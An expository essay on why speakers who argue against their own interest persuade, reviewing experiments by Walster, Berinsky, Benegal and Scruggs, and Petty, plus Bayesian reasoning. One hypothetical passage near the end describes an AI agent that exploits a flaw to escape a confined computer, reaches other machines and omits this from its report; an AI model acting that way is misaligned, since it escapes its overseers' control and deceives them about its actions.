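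Both versions of Jim also gave the same arguments. The extreme Jim was more confident in his conclusion, but he did not claim anything stranger, and a reader who accepts crime figures from a hesitant student has little reason to reject them from a confident one. Ng would presumably find the idea of extinction just as ridiculous if Amodei only guessed that it was possible.

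## Experiments on speaking against one's own interest

Jim had nothing obvious to gain from his answer about pornography, so Wood's readers had to predict it from his values. Listeners can predict what a salesman or a candidate will say more simply, from what he stands to gain. Self-interest is probably the most familiar reason to distrust a speaker, and it can produce either of the biases that Eagly, Wood and Chaiken described.

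Suppose a surgeon earns a fee for every operation. He may recommend an operation that he knows a patient doesn't need, which is a reporting bias caused by his interest. Or he may have come to believe, over twenty years of profiting from that belief, that almost everyone is better off after surgery. That is a knowledge bias, and he would give the same advice to his own brother. The patient can't tell from the advice alone whether the surgeon is lying out of greed or has convinced himself that the advice is right.

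If a surgeon who would earn a fee for operating tells a patient to go home and rest, she doesn't need to know whether the fee was more likely to bias what he believes or what he says. It gave him a reason both to believe that she needed surgery and to say so, and it evidently didn't sway him. A position against someone's interest is therefore evidence that the interest biased neither the speaker's beliefs nor the speaker's statements. But the patient can rule out only the mistakes that the fee would have encouraged. The surgeon might still have misread the scan, or trained under someone who thought that surgeons operate too much.

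American courts reason similarly about honesty. They generally refuse to let a witness repeat what someone else said outside court. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception when that person cannot testify and the statement was so damaging to him that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. A man who admits that he owes his neighbour 500 dollars is probably not lying, though he may have miscalculated the debt. In criminal cases, the rule also requires supporting circumstances if the statement could expose the speaker to prosecution. This is sensible because he may be confessing to protect his brother.

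A court that doesn't know about the brother will think the confession goes against the man's interest. The surgeon's patient can make the same mistake. If the surgeon is on a salary and has no free time until spring, sending her home saves him work, but she will wrongly credit him with giving up a fee. Whether he persuades her depends on her belief about the fee, which justifies trusting him only if it matches how the hospital really pays him. Amodei's listeners have the same difficulty because they disagree about which position would profit Anthropic.

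### A criminal who wanted stronger courts

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested the effect with a speaker whom few people would trust. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), students read an interview in which a career criminal argued that the courts should have either more power or less. Other students read the same arguments from a prosecutor.

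The criminal had almost no effect on readers' opinions when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when both argued for stronger ones.

Comparing the criminal only with himself would be a little unfair, because his two interviews argued for different conclusions and one may have been easier to defend. The comparison with the prosecutor avoids this problem. The criminal was as persuasive as the prosecutor, who had a respectable job and a much better reputation.

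However, he was only as persuasive as the prosecutor, who remained persuasive even though stronger courts would give more power to people like himself. So a speaker with a good reputation may persuade people despite an obvious interest, while one with a bad reputation may need to speak against his interest to get a fair hearing.

The textbook chapter *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, in Rozenberg Quarterly, uses the criminal to illustrate trustworthiness, which it describes as a matter of deciding whether a person has integrity. He is an odd example, because the students had no reason to think that a career criminal had integrity. To believe his statement about the courts, they only needed to see that he had no selfish reason to make it.

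His knowledge of the subject may also have made his surprising position more convincing, but it can't explain the difference between the two interviews unless his interests also mattered. A man who has spent his life avoiding punishment is well placed to say that it is easy to avoid. But he would have known just as much about courts that were too harsh, and his knowledge did little to make him persuasive when he argued that side.

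Two years later, Koeske and Crano (1968) compared congruous pairings, in which a speaker says what people expect from him, with incongruous ones. According to Wood, predictable speakers in their study were slightly less credible but no less persuasive, so the criminal who wanted weaker courts probably failed to persuade people both because he was predictable and because he was a criminal.

### A Republican against the "death panels"

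Politicians are useful speakers for testing the effect, because most people think they know what a politician wants. In *Politicians and Trustworthiness* (2010), David Combs and Peter Keller found that people trusted politicians more when they acted against their own interest. This finding is about trust in politicians, which is different from belief in what they say. A senator who praises a rival's bill may gain the trust of voters who still dislike the bill.

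In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, the political scientist Adam Berinsky (2015) directly measured belief in the rumour that Barack Obama's health care reforms would make elderly people meet government officials to discuss "end of life" options, including euthanasia. In August 2009 Sarah Palin, the Republican vice-presidential candidate in 2008, wrote that sick people would have to stand in front of Obama's "death panel". The claim was false, but a Pew Center poll that month found that 30 per cent of Americans believed it and another 20 per cent were unsure.

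Prominent Republicans had repeated the rumour, so a Republican who denied it was giving up a claim that helped his party. Berinsky expected him to be more convincing than a Democrat, whose party stood to gain from the denial. He also suspected that a Republican might be more convincing than a neutral authority, since committed partisans often doubt that such authorities are impartial.

In May 2010, two months after the reforms became law, Berinsky ran an online survey of 1,701 American adults. A control group read no story. Another group read a news story that contained only the rumour, quoted from opponents of the law. The remaining groups read the rumour followed by a non-partisan correction, which described what the law provided and quoted the American Medical Association and the American Association of Retired Persons. Two of these groups also read a final quotation dismissing the rumour,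 one from the Republican senator John Isakson and the other from the Democratic congressman Earl Blumenauer.

He then asked everyone whether the law required elderly patients to discuss options including euthanasia with officials. He was mainly interested in how many people firmly rejected the claim, because he thinks even a "not sure" helps keep a rumour alive. He also included two questions to catch people who were not reading the instructions, and 55 per cent of the sample passed both. These people are the "attentive readers" in the table, where all figures are percentages.

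| What people read | All readers: reject the rumour | Attentive readers: reject | Attentive readers: not sure | Attentive readers: accept | Attentive readers: support the reforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 57 | 31 | 12 | 51 |
| Rumour only | 45 | 46 | 36 | 17 | 42 |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 57 | 60 | 26 | 14 | 46 |
| The same, plus the Republican | 58 | 69 | 16 | 15 | 48 |
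| The same, plus the Democrat | 54 | 60 | 24 | 17 | 37 |

Among all readers, every correction worked better than leaving the rumour unanswered, but it hardly mattered who gave it. The Republican's correction did better than the Democrat's by 4 percentage points and better than the non-partisan one by 1, and either gap could easily be due to chance.

Among attentive readers, the Republican's lead over the Democrat grew to 9 points. This is the comparison that tests the theory, and the result is still uncertain. Berinsky gives a p-value of 0.147, which means that if the speaker made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15 times in 100. If the five groups were roughly equal, with about 175 readers each, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the lead runs from about −1 to 19 points, so the Republican may have had a considerable advantage or none.

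Isakson also seems to have persuaded mainly undecided readers. Of those who read his statement, 16 per cent were unsure about the rumour, compared with 24 per cent of those who read the Democrat's, but almost as many accepted it (15 per cent compared with 17). Readers who firmly believed in death panels may have decided that Isakson was wrong.

Two features of the design could have spoiled the comparison, but probably didn't. Berinsky took the politicians' quotations from the real debate, so one called the rumour "nuts" and the other called it a "blatant lie". In 2014 he showed both phrases to 1,354 people, attributing them to different speakers, and found no difference in how strongly the phrases seemed to reject the rumour. The story also mistakenly placed Blumenauer in Georgia, but follow-up studies without the error gave the same basic pattern.

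Isakson's correction was the most effective one among both Democrats and Republicans, though each group was too small for Berinsky to be sure of the differences. Republicans might have believed Isakson simply because he belonged to their party, but party loyalty alone should have led Democrats to prefer Blumenauer.

In a later policy brief, Berinsky (2017) calls the lessons of his study "clear" and concludes that citizens across the ideological spectrum find politicians credible when they speak against their partisan interests. His figures point in that direction but do not support so strong a conclusion, because the difference in his most direct comparison could be due to chance.

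Support for the law itself among attentive readers was 48 per cent after the Republican's correction and 37 per cent after the Democrat's, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.027). Much of this gap seems to come from a drop in support after the Democrat's correction. His readers supported the law less than those who had read only the rumour, although he had just told them it was false. The drop did not appear among Republican readers, few of whom supported the law in any case, so it must have come from people more inclined to agree with Blumenauer. Perhaps some of them disliked hearing a partisan defend his own side's law, but it would take another experiment to make this explanation convincing.

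Support was also 6 points higher after the Republican's correction than after the rumour alone. Berinsky says in his text that this difference is not significant, but a note under his figures marks it as highly significant. The text must be right, because a 6-point difference between groups of this size would not be significant.

### A week later

Berinsky surveyed the attentive readers again about a week later, and 699 responded. Among these respondents, 68 per cent of those who had read the Republican's correction had rejected the rumour the first time, compared with 61 per cent for the Democrat's and 58 per cent for people who had read no story. After a week the Republican's correction was still the most effective, but the share of its readers who rejected the rumour had fallen by about 10 points, to roughly the initial rate among people who had read no story. Taken together, the differences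 between the groups were no longer significant.

Readers may have forgotten that it was a Republican who dismissed the rumour about death panels. But the other two corrections faded as well, so this can't be the whole explanation. Most of the change came from people who went from rejecting the rumour to being unsure.

Berinsky suspects that corrections are risky because they have to repeat the rumour, and people tend to believe what sounds familiar. After a week, readers of the non-partisan and Democratic corrections were slightly less likely to reject the rumour than people who had read nothing. The difference was not significant, so it is only weak evidence that the corrections did harm.

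Later research also makes harm look unlikely. Brendan Nyhan, whose earlier experiments with Jason Reifler had found that a correction could strengthen a false belief, has since argued that researchers and journalists exaggerated how general the finding was. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, describes an emerging consensus that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. (A researcher who limits the reach of his own famous result is a small example of the effect that Berinsky was testing.)

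In October 2010 Berinsky ran a second experiment, with 1,000 people. Some read the rumour alone, some read only Isakson's correction with a description of the law, and others read both. People who read both rejected the rumour significantly more often than those who read only the rumour. A month later, among the 837 who answered again, neither group that had read the correction was reliably more likely to reject the rumour than the group that hadn't. Because Isakson gave the correction every time, the experiment shows that the effect of an unlikely speaker's correction fades, but not whether it fades faster or slower than the effect of anyone else's.

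A week is a short time for a politician who wants to end a rumour. The original experiments on the criminal and on the lawyer measured people's opinions just after reading, and an effect that depends on remembering both a claim and the speaker's reasons for not making it could fade especially quickly. Berinsky's results are compatible with this, but his corrections generally faded, so it is hard to tell whether this effect is more fragile than others.

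### Republicans and the climate

Benegal and Scruggs tried a similar comparison with climate change. According to Michigan Public's *Study* (2018), they gave people articles containing incorrect information about it, then gave different groups the correct information, attributed to a Democrat, a Republican or a scientist. This design is neater than Berinsky's in one respect, because his Republican always spoke after a non-partisan correction and so could only add to it.

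Benegal and Scruggs (2018) report in *Correcting misinformation about climate change* that Republicans who spoke against their partisan interest were the most likely to persuade people to accept the scientific consensus that humans are changing the climate. The size of the effect varied with the listener's party.

If credibility depends mostly on expertise, it is surprising that a politician can be more persuasive than a scientist on a scientific question. But listeners expect a climate scientist to say that the climate is changing, and some suspect that scientists have taken a side. Scruggs makes a related point in UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, observing that partisanship increasingly affects how credible people find science.

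A Republican who hears a Republican accept the consensus may simply be following him out of party loyalty, without considering his interests, just as she would have followed him in rejecting it. Loyalty could also explain why some Republicans believed Isakson. Democrats provide a better test, since loyalty should have drawn them towards the Democratic speaker. But many Democrats already accept the consensus, which leaves a surprising speaker little room to persuade them.

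Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?*, suggest that a speaker may also attract more attention by rejecting his party's line. This could matter a good deal in ordinary life, where people can ignore a senator's statement on the climate. It can't by itself explain the results of their experiment, because every group received its correction whether or not the speaker was newsworthy.

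### Weaker results since 2020

More recent experiments give less reason to expect a large effect. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) tested corrections about the threat of Covid-19, the threat of climate change and the efficacy of vaccines. Corrections that cited a scientific consensus were never more effective than ordinary ones, and endorsement by a partisan did not give them an advantage.

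This experiment differs from the climate experiment in that a politician endorsed someone else's statement of the scientific consensus, whereas Benegal and Scruggs had a Republican deliver the correction himself. But if party membership reliably made a correction more persuasive, we would expect some sign of it here, especially as climate change was among the subjects.

Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021), in *Partisan endorsement experiments do not affect mass opinion on COVID-19*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans on 21–23 March 2020. They found no statistically significant effects of partisan endorsements, or of messages from President Trump, on a wide range of health behaviours. Their experiment tests the theory less directly, because a politician who recommends a health precaution in a pandemic is not obviously acting against his interest. People were also hearing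 about the virus constantly, so one more message in a survey may have had little chance of changing what they did.

These results and Berinsky's uncertain 9 points suggest that speaking against one's own interest is not a dependable advantage in politics. The climate experiment is the best evidence that it sometimes helps. It makes sense that the effect varies, because listeners must notice the speaker's interest, agree on which position it favors and think of no better explanation for what the speaker did.

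### Interests that listeners miss, and others that they find

Berinsky's less attentive readers illustrate what happens when an interest goes unnoticed. His figures imply that among people who failed at least one of his checks, about 45 per cent rejected the rumour after the Republican's quotation and about 47 per cent after the Democrat's. This assumes that similar shares of each group failed, which fits his report that attentiveness did not differ between them. The quotation came at the end of the story, and someone who skims a story and misses that the senator is a Republican can't be impressed by his independence. (People who skim may differ in other ways too, as Berinsky points out, so closer reading might not have given them the same reaction.)

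A speaker can also have more than one interest. Isakson's party gained from the rumour, but he had helped to draft the end-of-life provisions that the rumour distorted. His denial would surprise a reader who thought only of his party, but a reader who thought of him as a co-author would expect him to defend his own work and would learn much less from the denial. Blumenauer had also helped to draft the provision, and he had reason to deny the rumour both as an author and as a member of his party.

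Carlos Curbelo, a Republican congressman whom Benegal and Scruggs name as a potentially persuasive voice on the climate, had a similar conflict. He represented a low-lying district at the southern tip of Florida that had preferred Hillary Clinton to Donald Trump in 2016, so concern about rising seas went against the party line but probably suited his constituents. Someone who knew only that he was a Republican might suspect him of a reporting bias toward the party line, which his statement would defy. He would look less brave to someone who knew the district and suspected him of saying what his voters wanted to hear, because his statement would confirm that suspicion.

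Walster's criminal could have had the same trouble. If readers had learned that he was about to face a parole board, his support for stronger courts would have looked like an attempt to seem reformed. His arguments would have been the same, and still unexpected from a criminal, but a wish to please the board would have been enough to explain them, whatever the facts were.

A related problem is that a speaker's interests can change after he changes sides. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, called for action on climate change while he was in office, which looked like a risk to his career, and he lost his party's primary in 2010. He later made the issue his career by running a group that promotes conservative answers to climate change. Someone who hears him today and remembers only the old party label is judging his credibility by an interest he no longer has.

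A political convert's first statements still count for something, because he made them when he could have lost his seat over them. Someone who wants to learn from him should therefore ask what made him convert and what he lost by it at the time. Once he has joined the other side, listeners can predict what he will say, and they learn little from his hundredth speech that they didn't learn from his first. The same is true of a politician who stays in his party but makes a habit of defying it. Listeners at first expect him to take his party's position, but eventually they expect the opposite because of his reputation.

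### Losing one's own side

Benegal and Scruggs cite Inglis's defeat to show why few Republicans speak out on climate change. The case is suggestive, but Inglis had also voted for the 2008 bank rescue, which many Republican voters hated, so his views on climate change may not have caused his defeat. If they did contribute, losing gave outsiders more reason to think him sincere, but he also lost the office that had made them listen to him.

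A speaker's own side may also explain his position differently than his opponents do. A Democrat sees a Republican who calls for action on the climate as putting the facts before his party, but another Republican may see him as letting the party down, which is a fault in his character. Petty and colleagues argue more generally that someone who speaks against his own group's interests can seem disloyal as well as unbiased. The speaker then loses credibility with the people he most needed to convince, while gaining it among people who never doubted the claim.

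This did not happen in Berinsky's experiment, where Isakson's correction was the most effective even among his fellow Republicans. But Isakson asked little of them. He denied a false story about the health care law but had voted against the law itself, so a Republican could believe him about the death panels and still oppose the reforms. Inglis wanted his party to accept a carbon tax, so a Republican who believed him had to give up much more.

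## Whether surprise makes listeners examine the arguments more or less

A voter who is surprised to hear a Republican like Inglis ask for a carbon tax may decide that he must mean it and take his word that the tax is needed. Or she may wonder why he wants one and listen closely to find out. The quality of his arguments matters much more if she is listening closely.

### Two accounts of the same surprise

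Wood's idea of a mental shortcut can be called the trust account. On this account, listeners infer from a speaker's unexpected position that they can trust him, so they accept his conclusion without studying his arguments. On the rival curiosity account, listeners want to know why he said something so odd, so they study his arguments harder, and surprise helps him only if the arguments are good.

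On both the trust account and the curiosity account, a lawyer with industrial ties should be unusually persuasive when he makes a good case for protecting the river. Listeners believe him on the first account and notice how good his case is on the second. A weak case would distinguish the two accounts, because listeners who simply trust him should still accept his view, while listeners who examine his arguments should notice that they are weak.

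Psychologists therefore give participants either strong or weak arguments, from a speaker whose position is either surprising or expected. If strong arguments persuade a group much more than weak ones, its members probably thought about the arguments, and if both persuade about equally well, they probably didn't. The trust account predicts a smaller gap between strong and weak arguments when the speaker's position is surprising, and the curiosity account predicts a larger one.

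This is a better test than asking people what they remember, which gave Wood the opposite result to Eagly and Chaiken. But it has a weakness in how researchers choose the arguments. They usually ask other people to think carefully about a set of arguments, then call those that produce mostly favourable thoughts strong and those that produce mostly unfavourable thoughts weak. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) sets out the objection that strong arguments then persuade careful thinkers better by definition. This is a serious problem for anyone studying what makes an argument good, but it matters less here, because detecting careful thinking requires arguments that careful thinkers are known to tell apart.

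### When a surprising speaker earns trust

Joseph Priester and Richard Petty found support for the trust account in *Source Attributions and Persuasion* (1995). According to Petty and colleagues, one of its studies varied both the quality of the arguments and whether the speaker took the position listeners expected. When he took an unexpected position, listeners trusted him more, and the quality of his arguments made less difference to how much he persuaded them.

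The effect was clearest among people with a low "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys thinking. People who scored high on it distinguished strong arguments from weak ones whatever position the speaker took. This makes sense, since people who enjoy analyzing arguments don't need to distrust the speaker to do it.

For everyone else, distrust seems to provide the motive to examine the arguments. People generally want their opinions to be correct, and if they can't rely on the speaker, they have to check for themselves. *Beware of vested interests* describes an experiment by Copeland, Gunawan and Bies-Hernandez in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. They were better at spotting faulty conclusions when the reasoning came from a corrupt local politician than from a highly regarded member of the community. The speaker made no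 significant difference when the conclusions were sound. If people had simply rejected whatever the politician said, they would probably have done worse on his sound conclusions, so they seem to have checked his reasoning more carefully.

### Giving up a scholarship

However, Petty and colleagues cite experiments in which other kinds of surprise made people study a message more closely. This happened when the message's quality differed from what they had expected, or when they learned that most people disagreed with them. Petty and colleagues suspected that the difference had to do with self-interest. A speaker who goes against his group's interest may be just as surprising as one who goes against his own, but he can also seem disloyal, so the surprise may not make listeners trust him more.

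In the first experiment, 66 students at Ohio State University read the opening of a letter about a scholarship at the University of Iowa. All were white and none had parents who attended Ohio State, so they had no stake in the groups involved. The writer, Bill Johnston, was a Black student whose parents were not alumni of his university.

Some readers learned that only one student could win the scholarship and that Johnston was a finalist. He argued either that he deserved it or that another finalist, David Matthews, did. Other readers learned that only one group of students could receive scholarships, and Johnston argued for either minority students or the children of alumni. The letter stopped before he gave any reasons, so readers could judge him only by the side he took. They rated their surprise and his trustworthiness on scales from −3 to 3.

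| Whom Johnston argued for | How this fitted his interest | Average surprise | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himself | Served his own interest | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| David Matthews | Went against his own interest | 2.13 | 1.86 |
| Minority students | Served his group's interest | −1.26 | 1.36 |
| Children of alumni | Went against his group's interest | 1.56 | 0.87 |

Readers trusted Johnston about a point more when he argued for Matthews than when he argued for himself. He also surprised readers when he argued for the children of alumni, but their average trust in him fell by half a point, a drop that chance could easily explain. The effect of arguing against his own interest differed significantly from the effect of arguing against his group's interest (p < 0.01).

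Readers also wrote down why they thought he had taken his position. Of those who saw him argue for Matthews, 39 per cent described him as selfless or used a similar word. Nobody who read about the scholarships for groups called him selfish or selfless. Readers seem to have had a ready explanation for a man who gives up his own scholarship, but not for one who argues against scholarships for students like himself.

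It is less clear whether readers thought him disloyal. Petty and colleagues report how many readers mentioned selfishness or selflessness, but not how many mentioned disloyalty. Readers may simply have been unsure what to think of him.

Another possible problem is that an argument for favouring alumni's children might surprise readers whoever makes it. Petty and colleagues checked this with 48 more people, using a white writer with alumni parents as well as a Black writer without them. Each writer surprised readers when he favoured the other group, but neither gained trust by doing so (1.42, compared with 1.38 for favouring his own).

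### Professors and shrubbery

The letter contained no arguments, so it could not show whether surprise makes people study them. For their second experiment, Petty and colleagues gave 288 white students a full newspaper article, supposedly by a student at another university. It proposed that Iowa offer certain students free tuition in return for taking part in a two-year service programme. The writer was either Black or a white child of alumni, and he wanted the programme for either minority students or alumni's children. Readers learned who he was and which group he favoured before reading the article.

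In the strong version, the money saved would help Iowa hire outstanding professors and Nobel prize winners. In the weak version, it would buy paint, mowing machinery and shrubbery. The weak argument is as logical as the strong one and has as much evidence, but students presumably care less about the benefit. "Strong" here therefore refers only to how appealing the benefit is, whereas a philosopher or a judge would also consider logic and evidence.

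Readers then rated the programme on several nine-point scales, and Petty and colleagues averaged the ratings. They also split readers at the midpoint of the need-for-cognition scale. The last column of the table gives the difference in ratings between strong and weak arguments, which measures how closely readers examined the arguments.

| Readers | Group the writer favoured | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
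|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | His own | 5.04 | 4.83 | 0.21 |
| All | The other | 5.94 | 4.65 | 1.29 |
| Enjoy thinking more | His own | 5.08 | 4.32 | 0.76 |
| Enjoy thinking more | The other | 5.80 | 4.84 | 0.96 |
| Enjoy thinking less | His own | 5.00 | 5.35 | −0.35 |
| Enjoy thinking less | The other | 6.07 | 4.45 | 1.62 |

When the writer favoured his own group, whether he promised professors or shrubbery made little difference. When he favoured the other group, the gap between the two promises was 1.08 points larger. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the gaps less than 2 times in 100. The curiosity account predicts this result, which is the opposite of what Priester and Petty found.

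Surprise raised support for the programme by 0.90 points when the arguments were strong and lowered it by 0.18 when they were weak. Based on the averages and standard deviations in the article, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a gain of roughly 0.3 to a gain of 1.5 points for strong arguments, and from a loss of about 0.85 to a gain of about 0.5 for weak ones. Surprise therefore clearly helped a writer with strong arguments, but it is uncertain whether it hurt a writer with weak ones.

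Nearly all of the extra scrutiny came from readers who enjoy thinking less than others do. Among them, surprise added 1.07 points to a strong article and subtracted 0.90 from a weak one. The other readers distinguished strong arguments from weak ones whether or not the position was surprising. The difference between the two groups is only just statistically significant, but Priester and Petty had also found that the speaker's position mattered most to people who enjoy thinking less.

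Some of the results fit the curiosity account less well. Readers rated the arguments as better when the writer surprised them (5.79 compared with 5.23 on a nine-point scale), which looks more like trust than curiosity. Surprise also raised overall support for the programme, but only when the writer was Black. Petty and colleagues suggest that white readers paid more attention to the Black writer's position. Some of them may also have been pleased to hear a Black student argue for a benefit that would go to alumni's children instead of minority students. Neither explanation accounts for the greater scrutiny, which did not differ reliably between the two writers.

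### Importance, surprise and a ready explanation

Wood suggested that the importance of the topic decides whether people study a surprising speaker's arguments. Chaiken's (1980) *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* provides good evidence that importance affects how closely people study arguments in general. In the experiment, 207 students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates. He then gave two or six arguments for sleeping less or for dividing the academic year differently. Some students expected to discuss his topic at a later session, and others expected to discuss a different one.

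Listeners who expected to discuss the speaker's topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the speaker's manners made no difference. Other listeners were influenced by his manners but not by the number of arguments. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994) reports a similar result for credibility. When the task was unimportant, credibility alone determined people's attitudes. When the task was important and the message was clear, only the arguments affected them.

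But importance can't explain the conflict over surprise. Petty and colleagues' readers should have cared little about fees at a university they didn't attend, and Wood's readers cared only moderately about pornography on campus. Both groups should have relied on the speaker and skimmed the arguments. Wood's readers may have done so when the speaker surprised them, but Petty and colleagues' readers examined the arguments instead. Importance more likely limits how much difference surprise can make, as a love of thinking does, because people who would study the arguments anyway don't need surprise to prompt them.

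The amount of surprise doesn't explain the conflict well either. If more surprise meant more scrutiny, people should study a letter in favour of Matthews hardest, since it surprised readers the most. But Petty and colleagues expect people to study this kind of letter least, because its writer has earned their trust.

Readers were already mildly surprised when Johnston nominated himself, perhaps because they thought it immodest, so choosing Matthews raised their surprise by only 1.64 points. Choosing alumni's children over minority students raised it by 2.82. The difference between the two rises may well be due to chance (p = 0.15), which weakens any argument that the size of the rise is what matters.

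The remaining explanation, which Petty and colleagues prefer, is the type of interest that the speaker goes against. It fits their results and Priester and Petty's, but neither study tested it directly. The newspaper experiment had no writer who went against his own interest, so the two kinds of interest can be compared only across experiments with different materials. It also didn't measure surprise or trust. Petty and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and recommend closing them.

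They also exaggerate when they say that the surprising speaker in earlier experiments had always gone against his own interest. Jim had no such stake in his answer, yet Wood's readers seem to have taken in less of what he said when he surprised them.

A better explanation may be that people stop looking for causes once they find one that clears the speaker of bias, as we would expect from Shaklee and Fischhoff's principle of minimal causation. Jim's readers could conclude that the evidence had persuaded him, and Johnston's readers could conclude that he was generous to Matthews. Nothing so obvious explained why he would prefer alumni's children to minority students, so readers who wanted an explanation had to look for one in his arguments.

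It would also explain why readers treated some predictable speakers differently from others. A man who nominates himself for a scholarship gives readers a reason to doubt him and so to check his case. A man who speaks up for his own group may seem merely loyal, so they have little reason to doubt him or wonder about him. Readers who enjoy thinking less than others do would then have skimmed the predictable newspaper article because nothing about its writer bothered them.

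An experimenter could test this by having Johnston favour alumni's children in every version, but telling half the readers that he changed his mind after seeing figures on how past scholarship holders had done. If a ready explanation is what reduces scrutiny, those readers should trust him more and be less influenced by the strength of his arguments.

### A warning with and without a mechanism

Suppose a listener expects the chief scientist of an AI company to tell a parliamentary committee that the company's systems are safe. Instead he says there is a 10 per cent chance that systems like them will cause a catastrophe within ten years.

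In one version of his testimony, he gives only this figure. In another, he also describes a test in which an AI agent had to finish a task on a computer with no outside connection. The agent found a flaw in the software that confined it, used it to reach other machines, and did not mention any of this in its report. An outside laboratory then ran the test 20 times and saw the same behaviour in 6. He adds that more capable systems will be better at finding such flaws, and that companies plan to give them more to control.

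If the listener thinks that he wouldn't say this unless it were true, both versions should worry her about equally, because she has taken the 10 per cent on trust and may not bother to follow the part about the flaw. If she instead wonders why he is saying it, the versions should affect her differently. The test gives her something to examine, while the bare figure leaves her with her previous opinion and perhaps some doubt about where it came from.

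A scientist whom everyone expected to sound the alarm might, for example, raise concern by one point on a nine-point scale, with or without the test. On the trust account, the surprising scientist might raise it by two points in both cases. On the curiosity account, he might raise it by two points with the test but by one point or less without it.

A careful listener might still not accept everything he says. She could ask whether anyone had told the agent to escape, and how 6 escapes in 20 tests imply a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The evidence might convince her that AI agents are hard to confine without making her believe the 10 per cent figure any more than before. A researcher who asked her only how likely a catastrophe was would then miss that the evidence had persuaded her about confinement.

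Comparing these two versions wouldn't prove that listeners had studied the evidence, because technical detail can impress people who don't follow it. An experimenter would need a third version, just as long and technical, in which the company had instructed the agent to escape and the outside laboratory had failed to reproduce the result. Listeners who were paying attention should find this much less worrying than the version with sound evidence.

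The scientist's reputation could also make people look harder at the mechanism. *Persuasion by Causal Arguments* (Tobin and Raymundo, 2009) reports an experiment in which all the participants read causal arguments from an expert in the subject. When the expert was also highly skilled at working out causes, participants studied his arguments carefully and found the strong ones more persuasive than the weak ones. So trust in someone's ability does not always make people less careful, even if trust in their honesty sometimes does.

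If careful listeners do accept his mechanism, the effect is also likely to last longer. Chaiken checked her students' opinions again about ten days later and found support for the idea that changes based on arguments last longer than changes based on the speaker. *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information*, a field experiment, followed people for 14 months. Attitude change lasted longer among those who were more involved in the issue and enjoyed thinking more, and the source's credibility did not affect how far they were persuaded.

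A sceptic who expects AI companies to exaggerate their products' power would find neither version surprising. But if she thinks the scientist is trying to raise his company's share price, she has the same reason to check his argument that people had for checking the corrupt politician's. The bare figure should do little to persuade her. The test is more likely to, because those people were no worse at recognising sound reasoning when it came from the politician. It will not help much if, like Ng, she has already decided that technology doesn't work that way.

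## How much an unexpected statement should change a belief

A listener who can't check the mechanism behind a scientist's warning still has to decide how much the warning alone should change her belief. She can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. To apply it, she has to judge how likely the scientist was to give the warning if the danger is real, and how likely he was to give it if there is no danger.

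### The likelihood ratio

Dividing the probability of the warning if the danger is real by its probability if there is none gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

odds of danger after the warning = odds of danger before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose the listener thinks the probability of danger is 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4. (All the probabilities in these warning examples are invented.) The speaker loses money or standing by giving a warning, so he warns with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and only 0.05 if it isn't. A warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of 12, which raises the odds to 12 to 4 and the probability of danger to 0.75. Kelley's augmentation principle is a rough version of this calculation.

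Kelley's discounting principle applies to a different speaker, a promoter who profits from alarm and warns with probability 0.9 whatever the facts are. His warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the listener's belief should stay at 0.2.

An unexpected statement is evidence for a claim only if the speaker is more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. A man who warns of disaster one day in a hundred, regardless of the facts, surprises people each time but gives them no information. The reluctant speaker's warning is strong evidence because it is much more likely if the danger is real.

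The reluctant speaker's silence is also evidence. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* starts from the fact that a rational person cannot expect new information to move her beliefs in any particular direction. So if a warning would raise the listener's probability of danger, the absence of one must lower it. If the speaker had a chance to warn her and said nothing, her probability should fall from 0.2 to about 0.1. People who treat a company's alarm as proof of danger should therefore have found its earlier silence a little reassuring.

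### Advice from someone with a known bias

In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision maker with imperfect advice can sometimes do best by consulting people who share her leanings, even if they are no cheaper or more pleasant to consult than others. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies this argument to foreign policy. When an adviser who nearly always favours a policy opposes it, he alerts a leader to its dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

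In one version of an experiment in *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2024), a computer draws a ball from an urn with eight blue balls and two red ones, and a participant wins a dollar for guessing its colour. Before guessing, she has to consult either a "blue expert" or a "red expert". Half the time, the expert knows the colour and reports it truthfully. When he doesn't know, he names his favourite colour.

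If she asks the red expert and he says "red", the likelihood ratio is 2, because he would always say so if the ball were red and half of the time if it were blue. The odds of red rise from 1:4 to 1:2, so she should still guess blue. Nothing he says should change her guess. But if the blue expert says "red", the ball is certainly red, because he only says it when he knows. Consulting him lets her guess correctly nine times in ten instead of eight.

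A neutral expert, whom the experiment did not include, would be no use to her either, although he would know exactly as much as the blue expert. If he knew the colour half the time and otherwise tossed a coin, he would say "red" for three-quarters of the red balls and a quarter of the blue ones. Hearing "red" from him would raise the probability of red to only about 0.43, so she would still guess blue.

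The advantage depends on her initial belief. With five balls of each colour, all three experts would be equally useful. The blue expert also misses half of the red balls, so a leader who consults only her own side will hear few objections, which shouldn't reassure her much.

Real advisers, unlike these experts, can choose what to say. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. She sometimes does better to leave out the aligned adviser, because this keeps the better-informed one truthful.

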